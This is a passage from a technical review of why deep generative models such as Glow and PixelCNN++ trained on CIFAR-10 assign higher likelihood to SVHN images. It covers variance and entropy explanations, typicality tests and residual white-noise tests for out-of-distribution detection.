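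The inversion could also have been an accident of one training run, so they trained five Glows from different starting points and averaged the five likelihoods for each image. The histogram was almost the same. This control is weaker than it looks, because the average of five likelihoods is at least a fifth of the largest one, so its logarithm is at most 2.3 bits below the highest of the five scores. When the scores run to thousands of bits, the ensemble's score is nearly the same as the highest individual score. Four models could have given a house number a low likelihood, and the ensemble would still have given it a high one if the fifth model did. Replications by other groups are better evidence that the inversion is not a fluke.

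The CIFAR-10 model gave SVHN better scores than CIFAR-10 throughout training. The inversion therefore doesn't come from training too long, and stopping earlier would not have helped.

None of these controls identifies the cause. Based on an approximation for the constant-volume model, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that SVHN images score higher because their pixel values have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10's but a smaller variance. They advised caution in using such likelihoods to screen the inputs of unprotected, user-facing systems.

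### Other groups, same result

Three other groups reported similar failures in the last months of 2018. Researchers already knew that an attacker could fool a generative model by deliberately altering an image. The new finding was that ordinary images from public data sets could fool one too.

*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and found an AUROC of 0.075 against SVHN. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) found 0.158 with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. Both papers also tested other kinds of outlier. The table shows a selection of their results, all from models trained only on CIFAR-10, with plain likelihood as the score.

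| Outliers | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Glow | 0.075 |
| SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.158 |
| Noise with two possible values | PixelCNN++ | 0.442 |
| CIFAR-10 images turned upside down | Glow | 0.506 |
| CIFAR-100 | PixelCNN++ | 0.524 |
| Textures | PixelCNN++ | 0.694 |
| Places365 (photographs of places) | PixelCNN++ | 0.748 |
| CelebA | Glow | 0.756 |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | Glow | 0.938 |
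| Gaussian noise | Both | 1.000 |

SVHN is the worst case in the table, so that row alone gives a distorted picture. For most of the natural photographs, likelihood tends to be lower than for the training data, as it should be, though an AUROC of 0.75 is weak for a safety system. The near-chance scores in the middle of the table are arguably as troubling as those at the top. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10, so a score near chance is understandable there, but upside-down photographs are clearly unusual, and Glow's likelihood barely separates them from upright ones.

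The ImageNet row also fits the asymmetry. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives ImageNet lower likelihood than CIFAR-10, and so does Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow trained on ImageNet. Choi and colleagues found a milder asymmetry with VAEs on the greyscale datasets, where the AUROC was 1 for training on MNIST and testing against FashionMNIST, but 0.423 for the reverse.

In Nalisnick and colleagues' ordinary Glow, SVHN house numbers have a slightly lower latent term than photographs, so on average they land a little further from the centre of the model's Gaussian noise distribution. Choi and colleagues inferred from SVHN's high likelihood that Glow maps house numbers closer to the centre than photographs. That would follow if the volume term were the same for every image, but in this Glow it varies.

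Both groups also improved on plain likelihood. Choi and colleagues' score, which penalises disagreement among five Glows, separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 perfectly, which suggests that the five-model average had left out useful information. Hendrycks and colleagues raised the AUROC for SVHN to 0.758 by training on examples of outliers.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argued in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that a detector tuned and tested on the same kind of outlier will look better than it is. They therefore set each detector's threshold using one outlier set and measured its accuracy on another. They ran 308 such experiments per method and described PixelCNN++ as having "surprisingly low accuracy", below that of random guessing in some settings. A simpler method, which flags images that a compression network reconstructs badly, beat PixelCNN++ on every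 data set.

Likelihood also performed poorly in that study, whose seven image sets did not include SVHN, so the problem isn't limited to SVHN's house numbers. Shafaei and colleagues suspected that PixelCNN++ estimates likelihood reliably only near its training data. That may be true, but unreliable estimates could be too high or too low, so it doesn't explain why such different kinds of models all overestimate the likelihood of SVHN images.

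Later replications agree closely. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) point out in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* that if we pair an image from each data set, the house number gets the higher likelihood about 93.6% of the time. They add that other detectors exceed 0.9 on the same two data sets, so the task itself is not hard. Flipping the rule to reject images with high likelihood would give Glow an AUROC of 0.936, but the flipped rule would accept random noise.

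*Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) examines where the high scores come from in PixelCNN++. This model predicts each pixel with a distribution that has a centre and a width, and a pixel gets high likelihood when the centre is close to its true value and the width is small. A model trained on CIFAR-10 predicted the pixels of SVHN's house numbers more accurately and more confidently than those of CIFAR-10 images. The high likelihood of SVHN images therefore comes from better pixel predictions, not from a numerical quirk.

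### Where the inversion does not appear

Some models trained by maximum likelihood on the same photographs show no inversion. Just and Ghosal fitted a single Gaussian to CIFAR-10, with a full covariance matrix that records how every pair of pixel values varies together. Its average log-likelihood was about 5,060 on CIFAR-10 test images and −199,000 on SVHN, and it separated the two sets perfectly. Two masked autoregressive flows also separated them perfectly. These flows use fully connected networks, whereas Glow and PixelCNN use convolutions (filters that apply the same local operation across the image).

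Fitting a model to CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't always produce the inversion. But the Gaussian's success doesn't mean that it represents dogs and trucks. A Gaussian divides each squared deviation by the training data's variance in that direction, so images score as low as −199,000 when they deviate in directions where the training photographs hardly vary. Those deviations could reflect a fine detail of how the two sets were produced, which would help little in detecting other outliers.

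Among Just and Ghosal's FashionMNIST flows, those that fitted the data better were worse at detecting outliers, the opposite of what people had hoped for from deep models. The smaller flow had an average log-likelihood of 613 on FashionMNIST test images and an AUROC of 0.918 against MNIST. A larger flow fitted much better, with an average log-likelihood of 1,749, but its AUROC fell to 0.735. A third kind of flow had the best fit, at 1,906, and its detection was no better than chance.

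Likelihood also did better in tests on data other than images. Choi and colleagues trained a single VAE only on legitimate credit-card payments, and its likelihood estimate detected fraud with an AUROC of 0.946. Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods on 47 tabular data sets, which are tables of measurements like those in a spreadsheet. Likelihood from a simple flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and inversion was rare. They attribute the difference from images to the smaller number of features in most tables and the weaker correlations between those features.

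How rare inversion is depends partly on how one defines it. Kim and colleagues count a failure only if most other detectors do better than likelihood on the same data and even the smallest of their margins is substantial. This excludes tasks on which every method does poorly. On the *yeast* data set, for example, likelihood scores below 0.5, but so do most of the alternatives. But if one added a poor detector that scored just above Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the smallest margin would shrink to almost nothing and this textbook case would no longer count. The plain definition, higher average likelihood for outliers than for ordinary inputs, doesn't depend on which other detectors one picks.

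### A flaw in SVHN

Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) showed in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* that SVHN itself has a defect. Its official training set of 73,257 images and its official test set of 26,032 come from different distributions.

They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which passes two sets of images through a trained classifier, fits a Gaussian to the internal features of each set, and measures how far apart the Gaussians are. Two random samples of 10,000 SVHN training images were 3.3 apart, while a sample of training images and a sample of test images were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2, and they should be equal when the split is random.

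The mismatch has little effect on classifiers, which may be why nobody had noticed it in a data set used mostly for classification. But when Xiao and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a VAE on SVHN, both gave higher likelihood to the test images than to the training images. The test set seems to cover only part of the training set's range, with a larger share of easy images. Pooling all the images and splitting them again at random brought the two distances back to 3.3 and restored the usual order, with training images scoring slightly better.

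In this section's experiments, the defect mainly affects models trained on SVHN. A Glow model trained on SVHN scored 2.057 bits per dimension, which is probably too low because the test images are easier than the training images. The same bias would exaggerate the gap in the reversed experiment, where a model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN. However, MNIST and FashionMNIST show the same asymmetry without SVHN.

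A model trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't use SVHN's training set, so a mismatch between SVHN's training and test sets can't cause it to assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs. The mismatch could affect the size of the gap, because harder house numbers might score somewhat worse than the official test images, but they would have to score worse by more than one bit per dimension to cancel the inversion. The mismatch also doesn't affect the results for clothing and digits, or the ImageNet model's higher likelihood for the two CIFAR sets.

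## How can another dataset have a higher average likelihood?

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher, on average, than held-out photographs. This gap has two main explanations, one based on the variance of the pixel values and one on the entropy of the data. In both, p is the distribution that produced the training data, q is the model, and u is the distribution that produced the unfamiliar data.

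### Same centre, smaller spread

Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood near a point x₀ by a quadratic:

log q(x) ≈ log q(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ C (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of log q at x₀, and C is its matrix of second derivatives, or curvature. Averaging over u, averaging over p and subtracting removes the constant. If both distributions have the same mean and x₀ is that mean, the gradient term disappears too, which leaves

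E_u[log q(x)] − E_p[log q(x)] ≈ ½ Tr(C (Σ_u − Σ_p))

where Σ is a covariance matrix and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If log q is shaped like a hill with its top at x₀, the curvature is negative in every direction. Inputs that stay near the top are then higher up, on average, than inputs that spread down the sides.

In a constant-volume Glow, only the latent term varies between images. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², and with the further assumption that both covariance matrices are diagonal, the formula reduces to one term per colour channel:

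(1/2σ²) [α₁² (61.9 − 49.6) + α₂² (59.2 − 52.7) + α₃² (68.1 − 53.6)]

Each α is computed from the weights of the layers that mix channels. The numbers are the variances of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, in that order. Each is summed over the 1,024 positions in a channel, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.25 per pixel for CIFAR-10 and 0.22 to 0.23 for SVHN.

All three differences are positive and a square can't be negative, so the sum is positive unless every α is zero. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10 and would score higher under any constant-volume Glow. They added that the noise distribution needn't be Gaussian, as long as it is log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density never curves upwards.

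This would explain why the gap persisted in their ensemble and throughout training. ImageNet has the highest variance of their colour data sets and SVHN the lowest, so it also fits that the model trained on ImageNet gave a much higher average likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, but only a modestly higher one to the two CIFAR sets.

They also tested this explanation by greying images, moving every pixel value towards 128. This reduced the variance and raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. In the limit, the image becomes a uniform grey square.

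### Where the variance argument can fail

The means of the two data sets are only roughly equal. SVHN's mean at each position lies within the range of CIFAR-10's means, and the largest difference at any position is under 38 of the 256 levels. If x₀ is both CIFAR-10's mean and the model's peak, any difference in means adds its square to SVHN's spread around x₀. A difference of about 28 levels at every position would cancel the variance gap in the first channel, so assuming equal means is reasonable only if typical differences are well below the maximum.

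The assumption of diagonal covariance matrices is harder to defend, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Suppose two pixels each have a variance of 1 in the training data and a correlation of 0.9, while in the unfamiliar data they each have a variance of 0.5 and no correlation. A Gaussian that matches the training data gives the unfamiliar data a log-likelihood 1.63 nats lower on average, even though each pixel varies less. The log-likelihood is lower because the difference between the two pixels has a variance of 1 in the unfamiliar data, compared with 0.2 in the training data.

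This happens with real images too. Just and Ghosal fitted a full-covariance Gaussian to CIFAR-10. The model is constant-volume and its log-density is exactly quadratic, so the expansion introduces no error. Yet SVHN's average log-likelihood under this model was about 204,000 nats lower than CIFAR-10's. Smaller pixel variances are therefore not enough to produce an inversion.

The derivation also treats the shifts in the coupling layers as constants. In a real Glow they depend on the input, which can change the shape of the density. For example, the two-variable flow z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ − x₁² with standard Gaussian noise has a constant volume term. Data from this model have mean (0, 1), variances of 1 and 3, and no correlation. Uncorrelated Gaussian data with the same mean but variances of 0.5 and 3 have an average log-likelihood 1.1 nats lower than the model's own data. The density has a dip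 at the mean in the x₁ direction, so concentrating x₁ there doesn't raise the average likelihood.

So the claim about every constant-volume Glow is too strong, though it would hold if the shifts didn't depend on the input. For the Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained, the evidence is the measured inversion, not the proof. Their formula also doesn't determine the sign for an ordinary Glow, because its volume term has its own curvature. The simplified version doesn't apply to PixelCNN or VAEs.

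Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) object in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* that the analysis assumes the latent and volume terms are similar across data sets, although the measured values differ considerably. The objection is fair for ordinary Glow, but in a constant-volume Glow the volume term can't vary, and the formula gives a difference in the latent term.

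In their own experiments, they found the same pattern in more models. They trained five kinds of flow on CIFAR-10, including a constant-volume Glow, and scored two series of images that ranged from simple to complex, as measured by compressed file size. One series was random noise averaged over blocks of different sizes, and the other was CIFAR-10 images with either averaging or added noise. Simpler images had a higher latent term in all ten combinations of flow and series. They also had a higher volume term in all six combinations where that term could vary. But averaging pixels usually lowers an image's variance as well as its complexity, so these tests can't separate the two effects.

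### Splitting the average into entropy and divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that needs no quadratic approximation. Adding and subtracting log u(x) inside the average gives

E_u[log q(x)] = E_u[log u(x)] − E_u[log u(x) − log q(x)] = −H(u) − KL(u || q)

The same steps for the training distribution give −H(p) − KL(p || q), the familiar decomposition behind maximum likelihood. The unfamiliar data therefore have the higher average when

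H(p) − H(u) > KL(u || q) − KL(p || q)

In terms of compression, H(u) is the average number of bits per image that the best code for the unfamiliar images needs, and KL(u || q) is the average number of extra bits per image when the code was designed for other images. If the unfamiliar images are simple, they can take fewer bits in total, even with these extra bits, than complicated images take with a code designed for them.

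For a perfect model, q = p, the condition becomes H(p) − H(u) > KL(u || p). The KL divergence can't be negative, so p must have higher entropy than u. Two data sets can't each have higher entropy than the other, which explains why the failure disappears when they swap roles. With imperfect models, the failure would occur in both directions only if the two models, taken together, fit each other's data better than their own.

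### A perfect model with the order reversed

Let p be a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, N(0, I), and let the model be exactly p. Let the unfamiliar data come from N(0, 0.8 I), which has the same centre and 80% of the variance in every direction. The model's log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the origin. That squared distance averages 3,072 for p and 2,457.6 for u, so the unfamiliar data score higher by

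½ × (3,072 − 2,457.6) = 307.2 nats

or 0.144 bits per dimension. The two terms of the decomposition are

H(p) − H(u) = (3,072 / 2) × log(1 / 0.8) ≈ 342.8 nats

KL(u || p) = (3,072 / 2) × (0.8 − 1 − log 0.8) ≈ 35.6 nats

and their difference is the same 307.2. The variance formula gives this number as well, because here the log-density is exactly quadratic and the curvature is −1 in every direction. For this pair of distributions, then, the variance and entropy accounts describe the same effect. (Multiplying every value by √0.8, or about 0.894, turns a sample of p into a sample of u, which is the Gaussian counterpart of greying an image.)

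If the unfamiliar data are moved away from the centre without changing their shape, their entropy stays the same, but the divergence grows by half the squared distance moved. Once the shift exceeds about 0.45 standard deviations in every dimension, the divergence outweighs the entropy difference, and the perfect model gives the unfamiliar data a lower average likelihood than the training data. To get a higher average, the unfamiliar data must therefore be close enough to the training data as well as having lower entropy.

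A higher average doesn't always mean that most individual inputs score higher. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to connect the two. Draw one input from each distribution, and let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of the difference in their log-likelihoods, unfamiliar minus ordinary. If μ is positive, then

P(the unfamiliar input scores higher) ≥ 1 − s²/μ²

In the Gaussian example, μ is 307.2 and s is about 50.2, so the probability is at least 97.3%. Chebyshev's inequality is very cautious here. Both log-likelihoods are close to normally distributed, and the true chance of the ordinary input scoring higher is below one in a billion. A detector with a perfect model thus has an AUROC of practically zero. (A two-sided test, which also rejects likelihoods that are too high, would catch these samples.)

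The mean difference grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the two datasets' likelihoods overlap less in higher dimensions. With the same 80% variance, the AUROC falls from about 0.37 in 10 dimensions to about 0.13 in 100.

Kim and colleagues studied this effect more generally. They show that, for a well-trained model and independent dimensions, a lower bound on the training data's advantage falls linearly as dimensions are added if the entropy condition holds. A falling lower bound allows a worse inversion but doesn't guarantee one, so they add a stronger condition on each dimension that makes the advantage negative.

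They also tested the prediction on images. They used independent component analysis to split the images into roughly independent components, then trained a flow on different numbers of components. With CIFAR-100 as training data and SVHN as outliers, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. For CelebA against SVHN, it rose from 0.121 to 0.471. With SVHN as training data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, it fell from 0.993 to 0.862. Reducing the number of dimensions moved the AUROC closer to 0.5, the chance level, in all three cases, as the theory suggests, but discarding components also removes other differences between the data sets.

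### How much of the gap is entropy?

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that CIFAR-10 is visibly more complex than SVHN and so presumably has higher entropy. They didn't measure either entropy, because estimating it in thousands of dimensions is difficult. But the scores Nalisnick and colleagues published allow some bounds.

A model's average code length can't be shorter than the entropy of the data it encodes. A Glow model trained on SVHN uses 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, so their entropy is at most about 6,320 bits per image. This bound holds despite the mismatch between SVHN's training and test sets, because it concerns only the images being scored. The CIFAR-10 model uses 7,339 bits for the same images, so its divergence from SVHN is at least 1,020 bits. SVHN images still get a higher average likelihood than CIFAR-10 images because their lower entropy saves more bits than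 this divergence adds.

The CIFAR-10 model needs 10,641 bits for its own test images, which is their entropy plus the model's misfit. If the misfit were zero, the entropy gap between the two datasets would be at least 4,320 bits. For there to be no gap, the misfit would have to be that large, or 1.4 bits per dimension, on the kind of photograph the model was trained on. These figures can't rule that out because nobody knows the true entropy of the photographs, but the full-size Glow improves on the reduced version by only 0.11 bits per dimension, so a large entropy difference seems more likely.

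However, the decomposition holds whatever caused the scores, so it doesn't explain them. The entropies of CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't depend on the model, so the divergence terms must account for why Glow shows an inversion on this pair and a full-covariance Gaussian doesn't. If SVHN has the lower entropy, KL(u || q) must exceed 200,000 nats for the Gaussian. For Glow it is at most 7,339 bits, because discrete images can't have negative entropy. A full explanation must include why this divergence is so small for Glow.

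Treating the models as nearly perfect raises a second difficulty. If no image could belong to both CIFAR-10's distribution and SVHN's, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every house number zero probability. KL(u || q) would then be infinite, and no entropy difference could offset it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that the finite scores suggest the models fit imperfectly. *Resultant* (2024), which builds on their decomposition, notes that both entropy and an accurate likelihood estimate matter for detection. The Gaussian example avoids this problem because its two distributions overlap everywhere.

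The entropy explanation also applies only to distributions, whereas a detector usually has to judge one image at a time. A single picture of a house number has no entropy, and the same picture could come from a varied collection or from a camera that produces only that picture. Measures of an image's complexity are at best proxies for the entropy of the distribution it came from.

### Adding noise to raise entropy

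If house numbers get higher likelihoods because their entropy is low, raising their entropy should remove this advantage. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, then added Gaussian noise to SVHN images before scoring them. The AUROC rose steadily as the noise's standard deviation increased from 0.001 to 0.02, and was close to 1 once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is about 2.6 of the 256 levels.

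Their theorem explains part of this. Independent noise raises the entropy of the data, and the entropy power inequality gives a minimum for the result. For a standard deviation of σ in d dimensions, the average log-likelihood of the training data exceeds that of the noisy outliers by at least

(d/2) log(e^{2H(u)/d} + 2πeσ²) − H(p) − KL(p || q)

The bound increases with σ. It leaves out the divergence between the noisy images and the model. This divergence can't be negative, so including it can only widen the difference.

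A rough calculation shows how much noise it takes to reverse the order. Gaussian noise has an entropy of about 3.40 bits per dimension at a standard deviation of 0.01, and 4.40 at 0.02. Adding an image to the noise can't reduce its entropy, so no model can average fewer bits per dimension than this on the noisy images. The Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues scores 3.46 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so with a similar Glow the reversal was bound to happen at around 0.01, where Kim and Yoon found it. Because the entropy of the added noise forces this reversal, the experiment does little to explain why *clean* house numbers score well. Noise also makes an image less like a photograph, so the divergence probably rises along with the entropy.

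The outliers aren't known in advance, so Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), adds noise to every test image in proportion to how unfamiliar it looks. A separate network, ResNet-152, already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, converts each training image into a feature vector. For each test image, SPEM finds λ, the highest cosine similarity between that image's feature vector and any training image's. It then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of (1 − λ)α to the pixels, where α is usually 0.4, and uses the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score.

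They also tested a version that discards the image and gives the flow only the Gaussian noise, scaled by (1 − λ) × 0.1. The table shows AUROCs for six of their ten pairs of data sets, using a flow called ResFlow. The table's last column uses λ as the score, without any flow.

| Training data / outliers | Plain likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
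| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Kim and Yoon take the noise-only result as evidence that entropy, rather than image content, determines the order of the likelihoods. The result does show that the flow's likelihood is very sensitive to the amount of noise. Doubling the standard deviation of pure noise adds one bit of entropy per dimension, or 3,072 bits per image, so we would expect noisier inputs to score lower.

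But the flow never receives the image in this version. The pretrained network measures how unfamiliar the image is and sets the noise level to match, and the flow then ranks the noise levels. The score is in effect a slightly less precise copy of λ, and it doesn't beat λ itself on any of the ten pairs. Almost any density model whose likelihood falls as noise increases would restore the order in the same way. The result therefore can't show that entropy caused the original inversion, or that the flow can tell house numbers from photographs. Kim and Yoon say they don't claim to outperform similarity alone in practice.

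They did look for cases in which the flow adds information. In one test, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that were only slightly higher for ordinary images than for outliers. These numbers alone gave an AUROC of about 0.76. With SVHN as training data, combining them with the flow raised this to 0.816 against CIFAR-10, 0.819 against CIFAR-100 and 0.785 against CelebA, so the flow does contribute information. However, likelihood alone already scores at least 0.995 on all three pairs, so adding the random numbers made detection much worse. The test also included none of the pairs on which likelihood fails.

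The FashionMNIST row is a problem for an explanation based on entropy alone. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow gave MNIST the higher likelihood, but Kim and Yoon's ResFlow ranks most pairs correctly, and so does their Glow, with an AUROC of 0.736. Kim and Yoon resized the images and copied the grey channel three times, which may explain some of the change from the earlier study but not the difference between their two flows, which they trained on the same data.

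Another of Kim and Yoon's experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained Glow on several image sets and used Gaussian noise as the outliers, so that the outliers' entropy at each noise level was the same for every model. The CelebA model began to reject the noise at nearly as low a level as the SVHN model, while the CIFAR-10 model began to reject it only at a higher level. Yet Kim and Yoon report that CelebA's entropy is comparable to CIFAR-10's. They attribute the discrepancy to KL(u || q), a term their bounds do not control.

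## Do outliers lie where density is high but probability is small?

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs, yet its samples never look like house numbers. This is possible because the probability of sampling from a region depends on its volume as well as its density.

The earlier scores give a rough idea of how little probability could be involved. SVHN's entropy is at most about 6,320 bits, so suppose for simplicity that there are 2⁶³²⁰ house-number images, all equally common. Glow's average score for them is 7,339 bits, which means a probability of roughly 2⁻⁷³³⁹ each. Together they would hold about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of the model's probability, or 10⁻³⁰⁷. A single photograph, at 10,641 bits, is far less probable than a single house number, but there are vastly more photographs. (Real scores vary a lot from image to image, so the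 exponent is only illustrative.)

### The Gaussian shell

Let the model again be a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 independent terms with mean 1 and variance 2, so it averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 78. Samples therefore lie about 55.4 from the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The log-density falls from its value at the centre by half the squared distance, so it is about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample.

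The model practically never draws samples near the centre because there is so little space there. The volume at distance r from the centre grows as r³⁰⁷¹, while the density falls as exp(−r²/2), so their product peaks sharply near r = 55.4. Moving from the peak to half that distance raises the log-density by 1,152 nats but lowers the log-volume by 2,129. The chance that a sample lands that close to the centre is below 10⁻⁴²⁴.

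Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but none of the samples resembles it. They conjecture that deep models behave similarly. For example, they never saw the FashionMNIST model generate the all-black image, although it gave that image a high likelihood.

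The analogy holds only loosely for a flow. In Glow's noise space, house numbers lie slightly further from the centre on average than photographs do. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried an "annulus method", which flags inputs whose noise vectors lie too far from the shell. With the CIFAR-10 Glow, it flagged 9% of pairs of SVHN images and 35% of batches of 25. With the FashionMNIST Glow, it flagged no MNIST batches. If house numbers sit in a high-density region with little probability, that region must be in image space, where the density also depends on Glow's volume term.

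### From sequences to a single image

Claude Shannon's typical set makes the idea of a shell more general. For a model q with entropy H(q), a sequence length N and a tolerance ε, the typical set contains every sequence x₁, …, x_N for which

| −(1/N) Σ log q(xₙ) − H(q) | ≤ ε

Each member of this set is a sequence of N inputs, not a single input. If the inputs are independent draws from q, the average on the left approaches H(q) as N grows, by the law of large numbers. The set therefore has probability greater than 1 − ε for large enough N.

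An outlier detector usually has one image, so N = 1 and this guarantee no longer holds. That doesn't matter for the standard Gaussian, because a single sample is itself a long sequence of independent values, and Nalisnick and colleagues note that one can then apply the definition across dimensions instead of across inputs. The condition becomes ½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, where d is the number of dimensions and ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. This describes a shell, which holds about 99% of samples when ε is 100 nats.

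Pixels aren't independent, though. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) say in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the only general concentration results they know of cover log-concave distributions and stationary ergodic processes (roughly, endless sequences with unchanging statistics), neither of which describes photographs.

Checking whether a single sample's log-density is close to the average can fail for a mixture. For example, a mixture could draw half its samples from each of two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, with the same centre but standard deviations of 1 and 2. Samples from the narrow Gaussian have a log-density about 2,129 nats higher than samples from the wide one, so the average is about 1,065 nats from both. A test that accepted only log-densities within 100 nats of the average would reject practically every genuine sample and accept points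 with log-densities in between, which the mixture almost never produces. Long sequences of samples avoid this problem because about half of their members come from each Gaussian, which brings the log-density averaged over the sequence close to the mixture's average. A photo collection with both clear skies and dense forests might be a mild version of this mixture.

### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test for a batch of M inputs. The statistic is

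t = | −(1/M) Σ log q(xₘ) − Ĥ |

where Ĥ is an estimate of the model's entropy, namely its average negative log-likelihood on the training data. To set the threshold, they draw 50 batches of size M, with replacement, from held-out ordinary images, compute t for each, and take the 99th percentile. A new batch counts as OOD if its t is larger. The procedure needs no examples of outliers, and it works with any model that returns a likelihood.

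The table shows the share of outlier batches that the test flagged while wrongly flagging at most 5% of ordinary batches. NotMNIST is a set of letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training data | Outliers | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
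| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Outliers are much easier to detect in batches of 10 or 25, where the results look excellent, than one at a time, because averaging M log-likelihoods shrinks their spread by a factor of √M. Suppose that the outliers' log-likelihoods are normally distributed with the same spread as the ordinary ones, and higher by one standard deviation. A test with 1% false alarms then catches about 6% of single outliers, 72% of batches of 10 and 99% of batches of 25. A filter in front of a classifier receives images one at a time, and outliers may not arrive together.

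Wang and colleagues tested single images with a two-sided likelihood test, which is nearly the typicality test with M = 1 but measures distance from the median. For PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69. Against CelebA, whose likelihood was already lower than CIFAR-10's, it reduced the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77, because a two-sided test raises false alarms on photographs with unusually high likelihood that a one-sided test would have accepted.

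With very large batches, the typicality test detects any set of outliers whose average log-likelihood differs from that of the training data. It has no power when the averages match, which happens in practice. PixelCNN's likelihoods for NotMNIST overlap almost perfectly with those for FashionMNIST. For a Glow trained on CelebA, t was smaller for the CIFAR images than for held-out faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and keep the faces. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

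A simple reason for the similar likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is that both come from the same larger collection of small images. Nalisnick and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result unsurprising because they mistakenly treat CIFAR-10 as a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two sets have different classes. The NotMNIST rows are harder to explain by the data alone, since one model barely detects the letters as outliers while another detects them easily.

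### Testing whether the residuals are noise

The typicality test reduces an image to a single total, and very different images can have the same total. Wang and colleagues look for structure that this total doesn't capture. They treat the image as a sequence of d values, subtract an autoregressive model's prediction of each one, and rescale the residuals. If the image comes from the training distribution and the predictions are right, the residuals are white noise, with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation between different positions. This property is weaker than independence, and it requires only the mean of each prediction to be right, so other errors in the model's density should matter less.

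The test uses the Box–Pierce statistic, a standard tool for time series:

Q = d Σ ρ̂ₗ²

Here ρ̂ₗ is the correlation between residuals that are l positions apart. If the residuals are independent noise, each lag contributes about 1 to Q. With 3,072 values, a correlation of 0.1 at one lag contributes about 31. For 32 × 32 colour images, Q includes only lags that are multiples of 96, which compare each pixel with others in its column, because correlations in outliers' residuals peak at those lags.

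The typicality test fails on a residual sequence that alternates between two values whose squares average to 1. The sequence lies exactly on the Gaussian shell, so a test based on distance from the centre accepts it, but the correlation at lag 2 reveals the repetition.

The table shows AUROCs for single images. The likelihood columns and the first white-noise column use deep autoregressive models. The last column uses a linear one instead, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of the earlier values.

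| Training data / outliers | Likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | White noise, deep | White noise, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
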